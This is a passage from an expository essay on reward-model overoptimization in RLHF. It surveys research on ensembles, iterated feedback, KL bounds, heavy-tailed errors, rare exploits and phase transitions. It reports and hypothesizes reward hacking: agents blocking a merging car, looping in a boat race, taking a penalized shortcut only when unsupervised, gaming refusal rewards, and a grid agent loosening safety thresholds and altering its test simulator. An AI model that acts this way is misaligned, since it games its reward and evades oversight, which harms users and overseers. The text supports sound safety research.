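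When overoptimization did occur, it was obvious. One PPO policy, asked for the closest airport to Seattle, named the right airport and then repeatedly wrote that it was a major hub and a popular destination for travelers. Any human rater who read the whole answer would have noticed the repetition.

Coste and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one. They trained five on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, measured by the variance. The scores in this example are invented, and the penalty is half the variance.

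| Response | Scores from the five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Exploit that fools one model | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Exploit that fools all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Taking the mean ranks an exploit that only one model overrates above the good answer, because one very high score is enough to raise the mean. The two more cautious methods rank the good answer above that exploit. All three methods rank an exploit that every model overrates above the good answer.

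Best-of-n with either cautious method showed no decline in gold reward, with or without label noise. With noisy labels, the final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than the average for a single reward model. Taking the ensemble's mean also helped, but gold reward still declined when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Adding a small KL penalty prevented the remaining overoptimization with no noticeable loss of performance, and the result held when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. Without an ensemble, the KL penalty had to be twenty times larger to prevent the decline, and it reduced performance considerably.

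These are strong results, but an ensemble can only detect mistakes on which its members disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it, because some errors appeared in every member, even when the members were pretrained separately. Those ensembles still worked better than ones whose members differed only in the last stage of training, the kind Coste and colleagues used.

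*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this limit. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average score converges to the best policy for the members' shared mean. If that mean equals the gold reward, the members' errors average out. If the members share a bias, the policy converges to the best policy for the biased mean, however many members there are. A mistake that most human raters make would be in every member's training data, so an ensemble offers little protection against it.

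### Language models as judges

For their story-writing experiments, Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter language model as the gold judge, using about 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories and labeling the story with more votes as the better one. The model matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used its outputs as labels to train the smaller judges, which were used to train the policies.

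The judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate but usually trained worse policies. Higher accuracy also went with a worse policy when two versions of the same reasoning judge were compared. The version from training step 250 agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of test pairs and the version from step 300 agreed on 82.3%, but the earlier version trained the better policy.

Quality fell after its peak in many of these runs, but by very different amounts. Raychev and colleagues measured quality in Elo points, based on which stories the gold judge preferred. With judges that answered immediately, policies lost an average of 60 points between their peak and the end of training, which means a final policy would win about 41% of comparisons against its own best version. With judges that reasoned first, the average loss was 130 points, or a win rate of about 32%.

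When Raychev and colleagues loosened the constraint on drift by reducing the DPO $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002, using an immediate judge, the peak gold rating rose from below 400 to above 1,100. Stiennon and colleagues eventually found a decline as they loosened the constraint, but the newer runs may have stopped before the ratings began to fall.

A policy could also get a high gold rating despite an obvious defect. In one run with an immediate judge, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak had the same opening line. The gold judge compares two stories at a time, so it cannot detect repetition across the whole set. Raychev and colleagues also had a different language model compare 80 pairs of stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. It chose the immediate judge's policies in 42 pairs, close to an even split, so the advantage measured by the gold judge may not hold for other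 readers.

### Repeated rounds of feedback

Gao and colleagues calculated that collecting new comparisons partway through training should help a lot, but they did not test this. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of data collection and training. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled them. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the labels and trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps.

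Overoptimization generally decreased from one round to the next, and the gold reward rose. For most methods, the gains diminished after three rounds. A small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth round, regardless of the specific choices Wolf and colleagues made.

The calculated gain from splitting a run into $k$ rounds is proportional to $\log k$, so it also has diminishing returns. A second round adds 0.69 units, a third adds 0.41, and a fourth adds 0.29. The match is only loose because the calculation assumes each round continues where the last one ended, but Wolf and colleagues found it safer to restart every round from the original policy. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from overoptimization in an early round.

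That is mostly good news for someone who hopes to correct failures as they appear, but correction worked best when the developers kept all their old comparisons and threw away the damaged policy. Keeping the old comparisons also gave the fourth reward model about four times as much data as the first, so some of the improvement may have come from more data rather than fresher data. The models were also tiny, with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 to 160 million.

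### Tests of the formulas

The hump appears in many settings, but many formulas can fit that shape. Rafailov and colleagues ran the most direct test, fitting Gao's reinforcement learning formula, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ with $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, to their win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, the kind of curve Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The experiment therefore supports plotting quality against $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ more than it supports either formula.

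The reinforcement learning and best-of-n formulas would have been hard to tell apart. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points. Suppose optimization raises the win rate by 20 points at the peak. At twice the peak's KL, the reinforcement learning formula predicts a loss of 1.5 points and the best-of-n formula a loss of 3.4 points. That 1.9-point gap is smaller than the standard error of a single measurement. At four times the peak's KL, the gap grows to about 12 points, so a test would be most informative well past the peak.

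The fit also can't hold indefinitely, because both formulas eventually fall without limit and a win rate cannot fall below zero. Rafailov and colleagues fitted their curves to results they already had, which is a weaker test than the one Gao and colleagues ran when they extended best-of-n from 1,000 samples to 60,000.

Aouad and colleagues tested a different law, in which the peak gold reward grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. They expected this form because of an information-theoretic argument. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts, tried values of n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded each proxy's highest average gold reward.

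With clean labels, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak height across three proxy sizes. It still explained about 95% to 96% when the labels were drawn at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed about a third of them. The law also held when best-of-n was replaced with a method that reweights the sampled responses to approximate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

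The exact form is less certain than those percentages suggest. Under $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 6,000 comparisons to 60,000 raises the peak 13% less than going from 600 to 6,000, while under $\log M$ the two gains are equal. A difference that small is hard to detect with ten proxies per fit. Statistical tests favored $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies with clean labels but could not distinguish the two forms for the smallest proxy. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted very slightly better.

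Aouad and colleagues collected 300 comparisons for every training prompt and increased $M$ by adding prompts, so the number of prompts also grew with the number of comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the growth they attribute to more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts. They leave tests with human raters, and with policies that are actually trained, to later work.

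The law's main limitation as evidence on gradual versus abrupt failure is that it fits the height of the peak and not the decline after it. It could fit two reward models with identical peaks equally well, even if gold reward fell slowly after the peak for one and collapsed for the other. Developers can therefore use the law to estimate how much they can gain from a dataset, but not how much gold reward they would lose by optimizing past the peak.

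Raychev and colleagues provide less evidence on this point, as they acknowledge. They plotted gold ratings against KL, but the original analysis had smoothed some of the KL values before saving them, and a few were negative, which is impossible for a true KL. They describe the result as "not a fitted KL scaling law". They also fitted a formula relating a policy's quality to its size and its judge's size, which explained 95% of the variation. But the formula used six coefficients for 16 runs, and they present it as a summary of those runs, not a prediction.

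### How smooth single runs are

Most published curves average over runs that can behave quite differently. Coste and colleagues also plotted their five reward models separately. The models had the same size, training data and settings, and differed only in the random seed, which changed the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Under best-of-n, some led to a clear decline in gold reward and others to none.

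A developer could not have told in advance which of the five reward models would lead to overoptimization. The usual check is a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons, which differed only slightly among the five. The model with the worst loss did not lead to overoptimization, while some with better losses did. Repeating PPO against the same reward model made little difference, so in this experiment the outcome depended mostly on which reward model the developer happened to train.

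Averaging hides this kind of variation. Wolf and colleagues mostly combined eight seeds by grouping the results into KL ranges and plotting each range's mean and standard deviation. That is a reasonable way to find a trend, but a sudden drop in one run would show up as a slightly lower mean and a wider spread.

Raychev and colleagues published single runs, with a rating every ten training steps. One of them shows what overoptimization looks like without averaging. A 4-billion-parameter policy, trained with a reasoning judge of the same size, reached a gold rating of 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. At that rating, it would win only about 15% of comparisons against its own best version. Over the same 140 steps, the policy's rating from the training judge rose from 1,808 to about 1,970.

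This loss was large, but it took long enough that anyone checking the gold rating every ten steps would have had 14 chances to stop. The ratings also fluctuated sharply. In the last ten steps alone, the policy's rating fell from 577 to 501, while that of a similar policy, trained with a judge that had no special training, rose from 414 to 542. Some of this fluctuation is probably measurement error. When Raychev and colleagues resampled their comparisons to estimate the uncertainty in the gap between two policies' peak ratings, the 95% intervals were typically around 200 points wide.

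With ratings that uncertain, a developer could easily mistake the start of a real decline for noise, or stop a healthy run because of one bad reading. More comparisons at each checkpoint would help, but in ordinary training people would have to make them. The judge's own rating requires no human comparisons, but it did not reveal any problem in this run.

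## Why averages are smooth and how a sudden fall can lie beyond the measured range

For average gold reward, experiments mostly support premise 1 of the hopeful argument, that the fall is smooth. They can't test premise 2, that no sudden fall lies beyond the measured range, but mathematics can show what properties a reward model would need for premise 2 to hold.

### The square-root bound

A simple bound explains why proxy reward rises almost in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Aouad and colleagues prove that if the rewards of the starting policy's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy within $K$ nats of the starting one can raise the average reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

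The proof begins with a standard inequality relating the averages of a function $f$ under two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$$

Let $Q$ be the starting policy, $P$ the optimized one, and $f = t(R - \mu)$, where $R$ is the reward and $t$ is any positive number. For a normal distribution, the last term equals $t^2\sigma^2/2$. If $\Delta$ is the gain in average reward, dividing by $t$ gives

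$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every positive $t$, so we can choose $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which makes the right-hand side smallest. The two terms are then equal and add up to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

At 10 nats, the largest possible gain is about 4.5 standard deviations, and doubling that gain takes 40 nats in total. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the same bound holds whenever extreme rewards are at least as rare as in a normal distribution. The bound depends only on how rewards are distributed under the starting policy, so a better optimization algorithm can't exceed it.

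The amount of data also limits the gain. Aouad and colleagues show that with $M$ comparisons the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$, where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. This limit exists because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the developer has learned nothing about the others. With 300,000 comparisons and $p$ = 1%, it equals the KL bound at 8.7 nats, so increasing the KL budget above 8.7 nats can't raise the maximum gain.

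Gains in gold reward are therefore limited at every KL, but the same argument doesn't limit losses. Because $t$ is positive, the proof depends on how rare very good responses are, while losses depend on how rare very bad ones are. Suppose the starting policy's rewards have a standard deviation of about 1, except for one response that has a gold reward of −1,000 and appears once in ten million times. That response lowers the starting average by only 0.0001. A policy that always gives it has a KL of 16.1 nats from the starting policy. The largest possible gain at that KL is 5.7 points, but this policy loses 1,000.

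Even if very bad responses are as rare as in a normal distribution, the gold reward at 10 nats could be anywhere from 4.5 standard deviations above its starting level to 4.5 below. The bound does not limit how quickly the reward moves between those levels.

### Why a decline needs a mistaken proxy

Some proxies would produce no decline in gold reward. Suppose the proxy reward for each response equals the posterior mean of its gold reward, which is the gold reward expected given all the comparisons collected so far. Aouad and colleagues show that expected gold reward then equals expected proxy reward for any policy chosen using those comparisons. A larger KL budget can't lower the best achievable proxy reward, so it can't lower expected gold reward either. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls a reward function with this kind of property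 coherent.

For example, suppose a new style of answer resembles good answers in the training data, but its gold reward is equally likely to be 2 or −4, and no comparison has tested which. An ordinary reward model might score it 2 because of the resemblance. The posterior mean is −1, so a policy optimized against the posterior mean would avoid the style. Gold reward therefore declines on average only if the proxy is misspecified, meaning that it overrates some responses relative to the evidence. Gold reward could still fall in a particular case under the posterior mean, which is only right on average over the true rewards that the data leave possible.

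The earlier result that independent, normally distributed noise can't cause a downturn comes from a formula that Gao and colleagues prove. If the gold reward $X$ and the noise $Z$ are both normal and add up to the proxy reward $\hat X$, a response with proxy reward $\hat x$ has an expected gold reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \left(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

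This is the posterior mean, and it ranks responses in the same order as the raw proxy, so best-of-n picks the same response with either. The downturn in the experiments must have another cause, such as errors that depend on quality or noise that isn't normal.

### Light and heavy tails

The shape of the noise matters most at extreme values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential, as with financial returns. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats proxy reward as true quality plus noise, and proves that KL limits offer little protection when the noise is heavy-tailed.

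The proof constructs a policy that exploits rare, enormous errors. It raises the total probability of responses whose error exceeds some large value $t$ to, say, $10/t$, which increases average proxy reward by about 10 or more. The table shows the KL this requires if errors above $t$ originally have probability $1/t^3$ (a heavy tail) or $e^{-t}$ (a light tail).

| Error size t | How often the policy gives such a response | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
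|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the required KL shrinks toward zero as $t$ grows. This is still true if the 10 is replaced with a larger number, so a policy can reach any proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy that close can't be noticeably better than the starting one.

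Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, but the theorem shows only that the extra proxy reward brings no gain in quality. Whether quality falls below its starting level depends on how bad the extreme responses are. The theorem also shows that such policies exist, but not that training will produce them.

They get a similar result for keeping only responses above a proxy-reward threshold, which is close to what best-of-n does. If the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail, the average quality of the selected responses returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. Independent noise can therefore make average quality rise and then fall, because a moderate threshold can select mostly good responses while an extreme one selects mostly responses that scored high because of error. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average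 quality keeps rising instead.

Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts generated by a chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched for strings of text that would score unusually high. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 points of proxy reward.

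Heavy tails therefore probably did not cause the decline in the 2022 experiments, though Kwa and colleagues note that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the public ones. They think the more likely cause is that errors depend on quality, because the responses a reward model overrates most tend to have features people dislike. Their theorem guarantees high quality under light-tailed error only if error and quality are independent. Without independence, even a small, bounded error can greatly reduce quality, and it can easily go undetected in 16,000 samples.

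### A rare exploit beyond the measured range

Suppose a proxy matches the gold reward exactly on ordinary responses, whose scores are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One exploit has a gold reward of −10 but always gets the highest proxy reward. If the starting policy produces the exploit with probability $p$, best-of-n selects it with probability $1 - (1 - p)^n$. The table compares an exploit that appears once in 10 million responses with one that appears once in 100. All the numbers are invented.

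| n | KL by the usual formula (nats) | Exploit chosen, p = 1 in 10 million | Mean gold reward | Exploit chosen, p = 1 in 100 | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.0001% | 1.5 | 10% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.001% | 2.5 | 63% | −5.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.01% | 3.2 | 100% | −10.0 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.6% | 4.2 | 100% | −10.0 |
| 1.05 million | 12.9 | 10% | 3.4 | 100% | −10.0 |
| 23 million | 16.0 | 90% | −8.5 | 100% | −10.0 |

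With the rarer exploit, someone who stopped at 10 nats would see gold reward still rising. If they drew 60,000 responses to each of 100 prompts, there would be a 55% chance that none of the responses contained the exploit. Yet at 16 nats, gold reward would be more than 12 points lower than at 10. With the more common exploit, the fall is well under way by n = 100 and would be easy to see.

For any rare exploit, the chance of selection rises from 10% to 90% over about 3 nats of KL. Making the exploit more common moves the fall to lower KL but barely changes its width. The curve below 10 nats therefore contains almost no information about a fall at 16 nats.

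How quickly a developer covers those 3 nats depends on the optimization method. Best-of-n needs about 22 times as many samples. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so going from 12.9 to 16 nats takes only about 11% more steps. A fall that is slow when measured in samples can therefore be quick in training steps, although reinforcement learning might reach the exploit at a different KL.

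Developers may be able to estimate some risks that are too rare to show up in testing but common enough to occur in deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to elicit a particular behavior, without waiting for the behavior to occur. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so a test with 1,000 queries can forecast the highest probability among 100,000. A similar method might show that an exploit was becoming more likely before it affected the average. But developers have to know which behavior to look for, and the method forecasts the effect of more queries, not of more optimization pressure.

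### Catastrophe under unlimited optimization

The rare exploit is a single flaw in an otherwise perfect proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study the more general case of a very capable agent that fully understands its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy. In one example, a coding agent manages a power grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also alters the simulator used to test its code, leaving the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

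They call a result catastrophic if its true value falls below a safety threshold set between two cases. In the first, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and do no harm. In the second, a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information $I$ that the proxy must contain about the true reward for the agent to stay above the threshold:

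$$I \ge \frac{1}{a}\, D(v \,\|\, q)$$

Here $v$ is the safety threshold, and $q$ is slightly above the average true value obtained by maximizing a random reward function. The term $D(v \,\|\, q)$ is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $v$ and $q$. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and $a$ is the largest of these probabilities.

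If $v$ = 0.5, $q$ = 0.001 and $a$ is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits. A comparison between two responses provides at most one bit, so the developer would need at least that many comparisons. These values are made up, and Marklund and colleagues think the requirement for real agents would be far larger.

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one kind of blackout is bad learns nothing about a slightly different blackout. This is a severe assumption, since generalization is what makes reward models useful. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes that share a reward, and argue that a whole group may be no more attainable than a single outcome. But their argument depends on similar outcomes being possible in the same environments, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalization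 to later work.

They also prove that limited optimization can help, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a developer can provide, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure give better results than an uninformed policy, as long as some of the best uninformed policies are truly better than others.

These theorems describe a gain under limited optimization pressure and a catastrophe under unlimited pressure, but they do not establish whether the decline between them is gradual or sudden. They do give reason to doubt that gold reward would eventually settle at a harmless level. They also assume that the proxy never changes. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy during training as one remedy, but that works only if developers notice the problem in time.

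### Averaging over prompts

A smooth average can also hide jumps within the measured range. Gao and colleagues show how best-of-n answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", to which the correct answer is a sponge.

| n | Answer chosen | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
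| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward never falls, because a larger sample can only replace the chosen answer with one the proxy scores higher. The gold reward rises, falls and rises again. Best-of-n selects the right answer at n = 10 but no longer does at n = 30. The gold model isn't reliable here either, since it scores the "pothole" answer above the "sponge" answer.

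On any one question, gold reward stays flat until a new answer takes over, then jumps. These jumps happen at different values of n and in different directions, so the average over many questions is smooth. The same can happen with exploits. Suppose every prompt has its own exploit, and the exploits' base probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 100 to 1 in a trillion. Each extra nat then causes about another 4% of the prompts to fail. Average gold reward declines steadily, even though each prompt switches to its exploit within about 3 nats.

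This kind of averaging is a reason for optimism about premise 2. If a reward model has many small, unrelated flaws that vary in rarity, the total damage grows gradually, and a curve fitted to the early part may predict the later part quite well. But averaging smooths the curve only if the prompts fail at different points in optimization. If the same exploit works on every prompt, the prompts fail together and the average also drops suddenly.

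Reinforcement learning makes shared failures more likely because every prompt trains the same parameters, so a behavior rewarded on one prompt can spread to the rest. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, for example, nearly every story had the same opening line.

It is also hard to tell from an average how bad the worst answers are. If mean gold reward falls by 0.1 points, every answer may have become 0.1 points worse, or 1% of the answers may have become 10 points worse. The difference hardly matters for summaries of Reddit posts, but it matters a great deal if some of the answers control a power grid.

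### Metrics that create or hide a jump

Researchers also disagree about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Premise 2 depends on failures being predictable by this kind of extrapolation.

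*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a model must get ten tokens (the words or pieces of words that it generates) right to complete a task. If its chance of getting each token right rises from 70% to 90%, its chance of a perfect answer rises from 3% to 35%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls only from 3 to 1. The same improvement looks sudden when measured by perfect answers and steady when measured by wrong tokens.

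"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits appeared to jump with model size, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both of which give no credit for a partly correct answer.

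A smooth curve is only reassuring if it measures what people care about. Suppose that fooling a reviewer takes a false argument with ten steps, each of which has to look right. If a policy's success rate on each step rises from 70% to 90%, its rate of successful deception rises from about 3% to 35%. A chart of success per step would look smooth, but the harm would come from the successful deceptions. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument therefore helps with forecasting, because a developer who tracks the individual steps can see the change coming, but it doesn't make the change in harm any less sudden.

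Some abrupt changes remain under smoother metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On two sets of exam questions and two sets of math problems, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually rather than in a jump. Extrapolating the flat part of the curve would not have predicted this improvement. For the exam questions, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability assigned to the right answer instead of accuracy. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes the claim that a better metric makes emergence disappear, and lists modular arithmetic and some translation tasks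 among the exceptions.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) partly reconcile the two sides. They trained small models on addition, using hundreds of random seeds at each size, and tested them on numbers longer than those in training. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, successes and failures. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, and so did the average score, but the most common result jumped. A series of single runs, one at each size, could show either a jump or a steady rise, depending on the seeds.

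Zhao and colleagues still saw the two groups when they used a continuous measure of error. They found a similar split in a language model with 500 million parameters after resetting its last layers in 80 different ways and training it further. When exam questions made up 10% of the training data, some copies learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and others scored close to zero.

If overoptimization works the same way, the average over many runs could fall smoothly while each run either stays sound or collapses. In a mild example, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models with different seeds, and only some of them led to a decline. Training many seeds would then provide a warning, because a few runs would collapse at an optimization pressure or model size where most were still sound. Zhao and colleagues found that the first successful runs appeared at model sizes well below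 those where most runs succeeded. But training many copies of a large model is prohibitively expensive.

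## What happens when the model becomes more capable

Premise 3 of the hopeful argument is that greater capability affects true quality in the same way as greater optimization pressure. The reward-model curves provide little evidence about this, because nearly all of them come from optimizing one model harder, and Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of policy. Other researchers have varied capability directly, or followed a policy through training as it learned to exploit a flawed reward. Most of their rewards come from hand-written formulas, test programs or language-model judges, so their results are only indirect evidence about human feedback.

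True quality can drop suddenly during a training run, or between one model and a slightly larger one. A policy can also switch to a new kind of behavior, with or without a sudden drop in its score. A developer who checks true quality often can stop a run that is going bad and return to an earlier copy of the policy. A sudden drop across model sizes is a bigger problem for the hopeful argument, because tests on one generation of models would then be a poor guide to the next.

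### Phase transitions in small agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained reinforcement-learning agents on flawed proxy rewards and scored them on the true rewards. In four simulations, the agents controlled self-driving cars in traffic, set social-distancing rules during a COVID epidemic, flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, or gave insulin to a patient with diabetes. Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies, each paired with a true reward, and varied the agents' number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

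| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did true reward fall with size? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
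| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

In a phase transition, the agent's behavior changes qualitatively once the agent reaches a certain size, and true reward drops sharply. This happened in four of the five cases where larger agents did worse. The exception was insulin dosing, where larger agents reduced the patient's risk by giving more insulin, which cost more overall.

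The clearest example involves cars merging onto a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small agents let their car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger agents stopped the car on the ramp and left it there.

To see how this raises the proxy reward, suppose that 19 cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and each has a kilometer to go. If the ramp car merges, all 20 drive at 20 meters per second and arrive in 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 25 meters per second and arrive in 40 seconds. Average speed rises to 23.75 meters per second, even counting the stopped car as zero. But if that car is stuck for ten minutes, the average commute rises to 68 seconds. (These numbers are invented.)

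The larger agent's behavior in the COVID transition is easier to defend. It imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the political cost of imposing restrictions before people can see an outbreak.

Pan and colleagues also tested three other changes, each in one simulation. Longer training in Riverraid raised the true reward and then lowered it. Finer control over the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed roughly constant. More testing for infections did the same in the COVID simulation, though the drop was slight. A developer who watched only the proxy would have missed the last two declines.

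The Riverraid result fits poorly with premise 3. When the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training eventually lowered the true reward but a larger network did not, so optimization pressure and capability had different effects under the same flaw.

These experiments show that a phase transition can happen, but they are weak evidence about how often one would happen in a language model. The agents were tiny, and the one that Pan and colleagues used as a trusted baseline in the highway example had only four hidden units. The proxy in that example was also the only one they tested that correlated negatively with the true reward, whereas a reward model trained on human comparisons would normally start with a positive correlation. There were also few agents, with between 10 and 23 clearly good or bad ones for each of the five flaws they studied further.

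They used those agents to test whether a program could spot a bad policy by comparing its actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Some detectors worked well on some flaws, but every detector performed close to chance on at least one flaw.

### Hacking rates across sizes of language model

Recent studies of language models mostly measure reward hacking, in which a model earns a high proxy reward through an exploit instead of doing the task. Several studies found no trend toward more hacking in larger models, though Pan's results might suggest one.

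Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer questions about images and refuse unsafe ones. Their simplest reward checked only the form of a response and strongly favored refusals. A much larger model judged 42.6% of responses to be hacks for the trained model with 2 billion parameters, 33.2% for the one with 4 billion, 19.1% for 8 billion and 18.3% for 32 billion. However, 54.9% of the largest trained model's responses were still worse than before reinforcement learning.

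The effect of model size also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test that rewarded one exact refusal phrase, the hacking rate with the DAPO algorithm fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. With the RLOO algorithm, it stayed at 67% to 68%.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that policy size had almost no effect on reward hacking. They trained policies to answer medical questions, using a language model as the training judge to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the criteria newly marked as met were rejected by all three stronger judges. With a weak training judge, this share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters alike.

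Quality also declined gradually. The 7-billion-parameter policy's score on a separate health benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger training judge, the share of wrongly credited criteria stayed between 15% and 21% and the benchmark score kept rising. A better judge therefore made more difference than a larger policy.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on simple text games with a hidden true reward. In a boat race, models of every size learned to step back and forth over one rewarded square instead of completing laps. Another game had a dangerous shortcut that was penalized only when a supervisor was present. In that game, the true reward ended near zero for the smallest models, around 10 in two of three runs at 7 billion parameters, and around 25 at 14 billion.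 The untrained models showed no comparable gap between observed and true reward, so training produced the gap.

Reasoning is another form of capability. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) added a bonus to the reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned before answering exploited the bonus sooner than models that did not, but both kinds eventually used the word almost as often as possible.

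These mixed results make sense if greater capability makes a model better at both hacking and doing the task properly. Refusing every question takes no skill, so a larger model gains little from that exploit and more from answering properly. If an exploit is hard to find or carry out, a larger model may be the first to manage it. Premise 3 is therefore too simple, because more capability can reduce hacking in cases where more optimization pressure would increase it.

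None of the studies found a sudden rise in hacking at a particular size. But they tested at most four sizes and stopped at 32 billion parameters, so they could easily have missed one.

### How hacking takes over a training run

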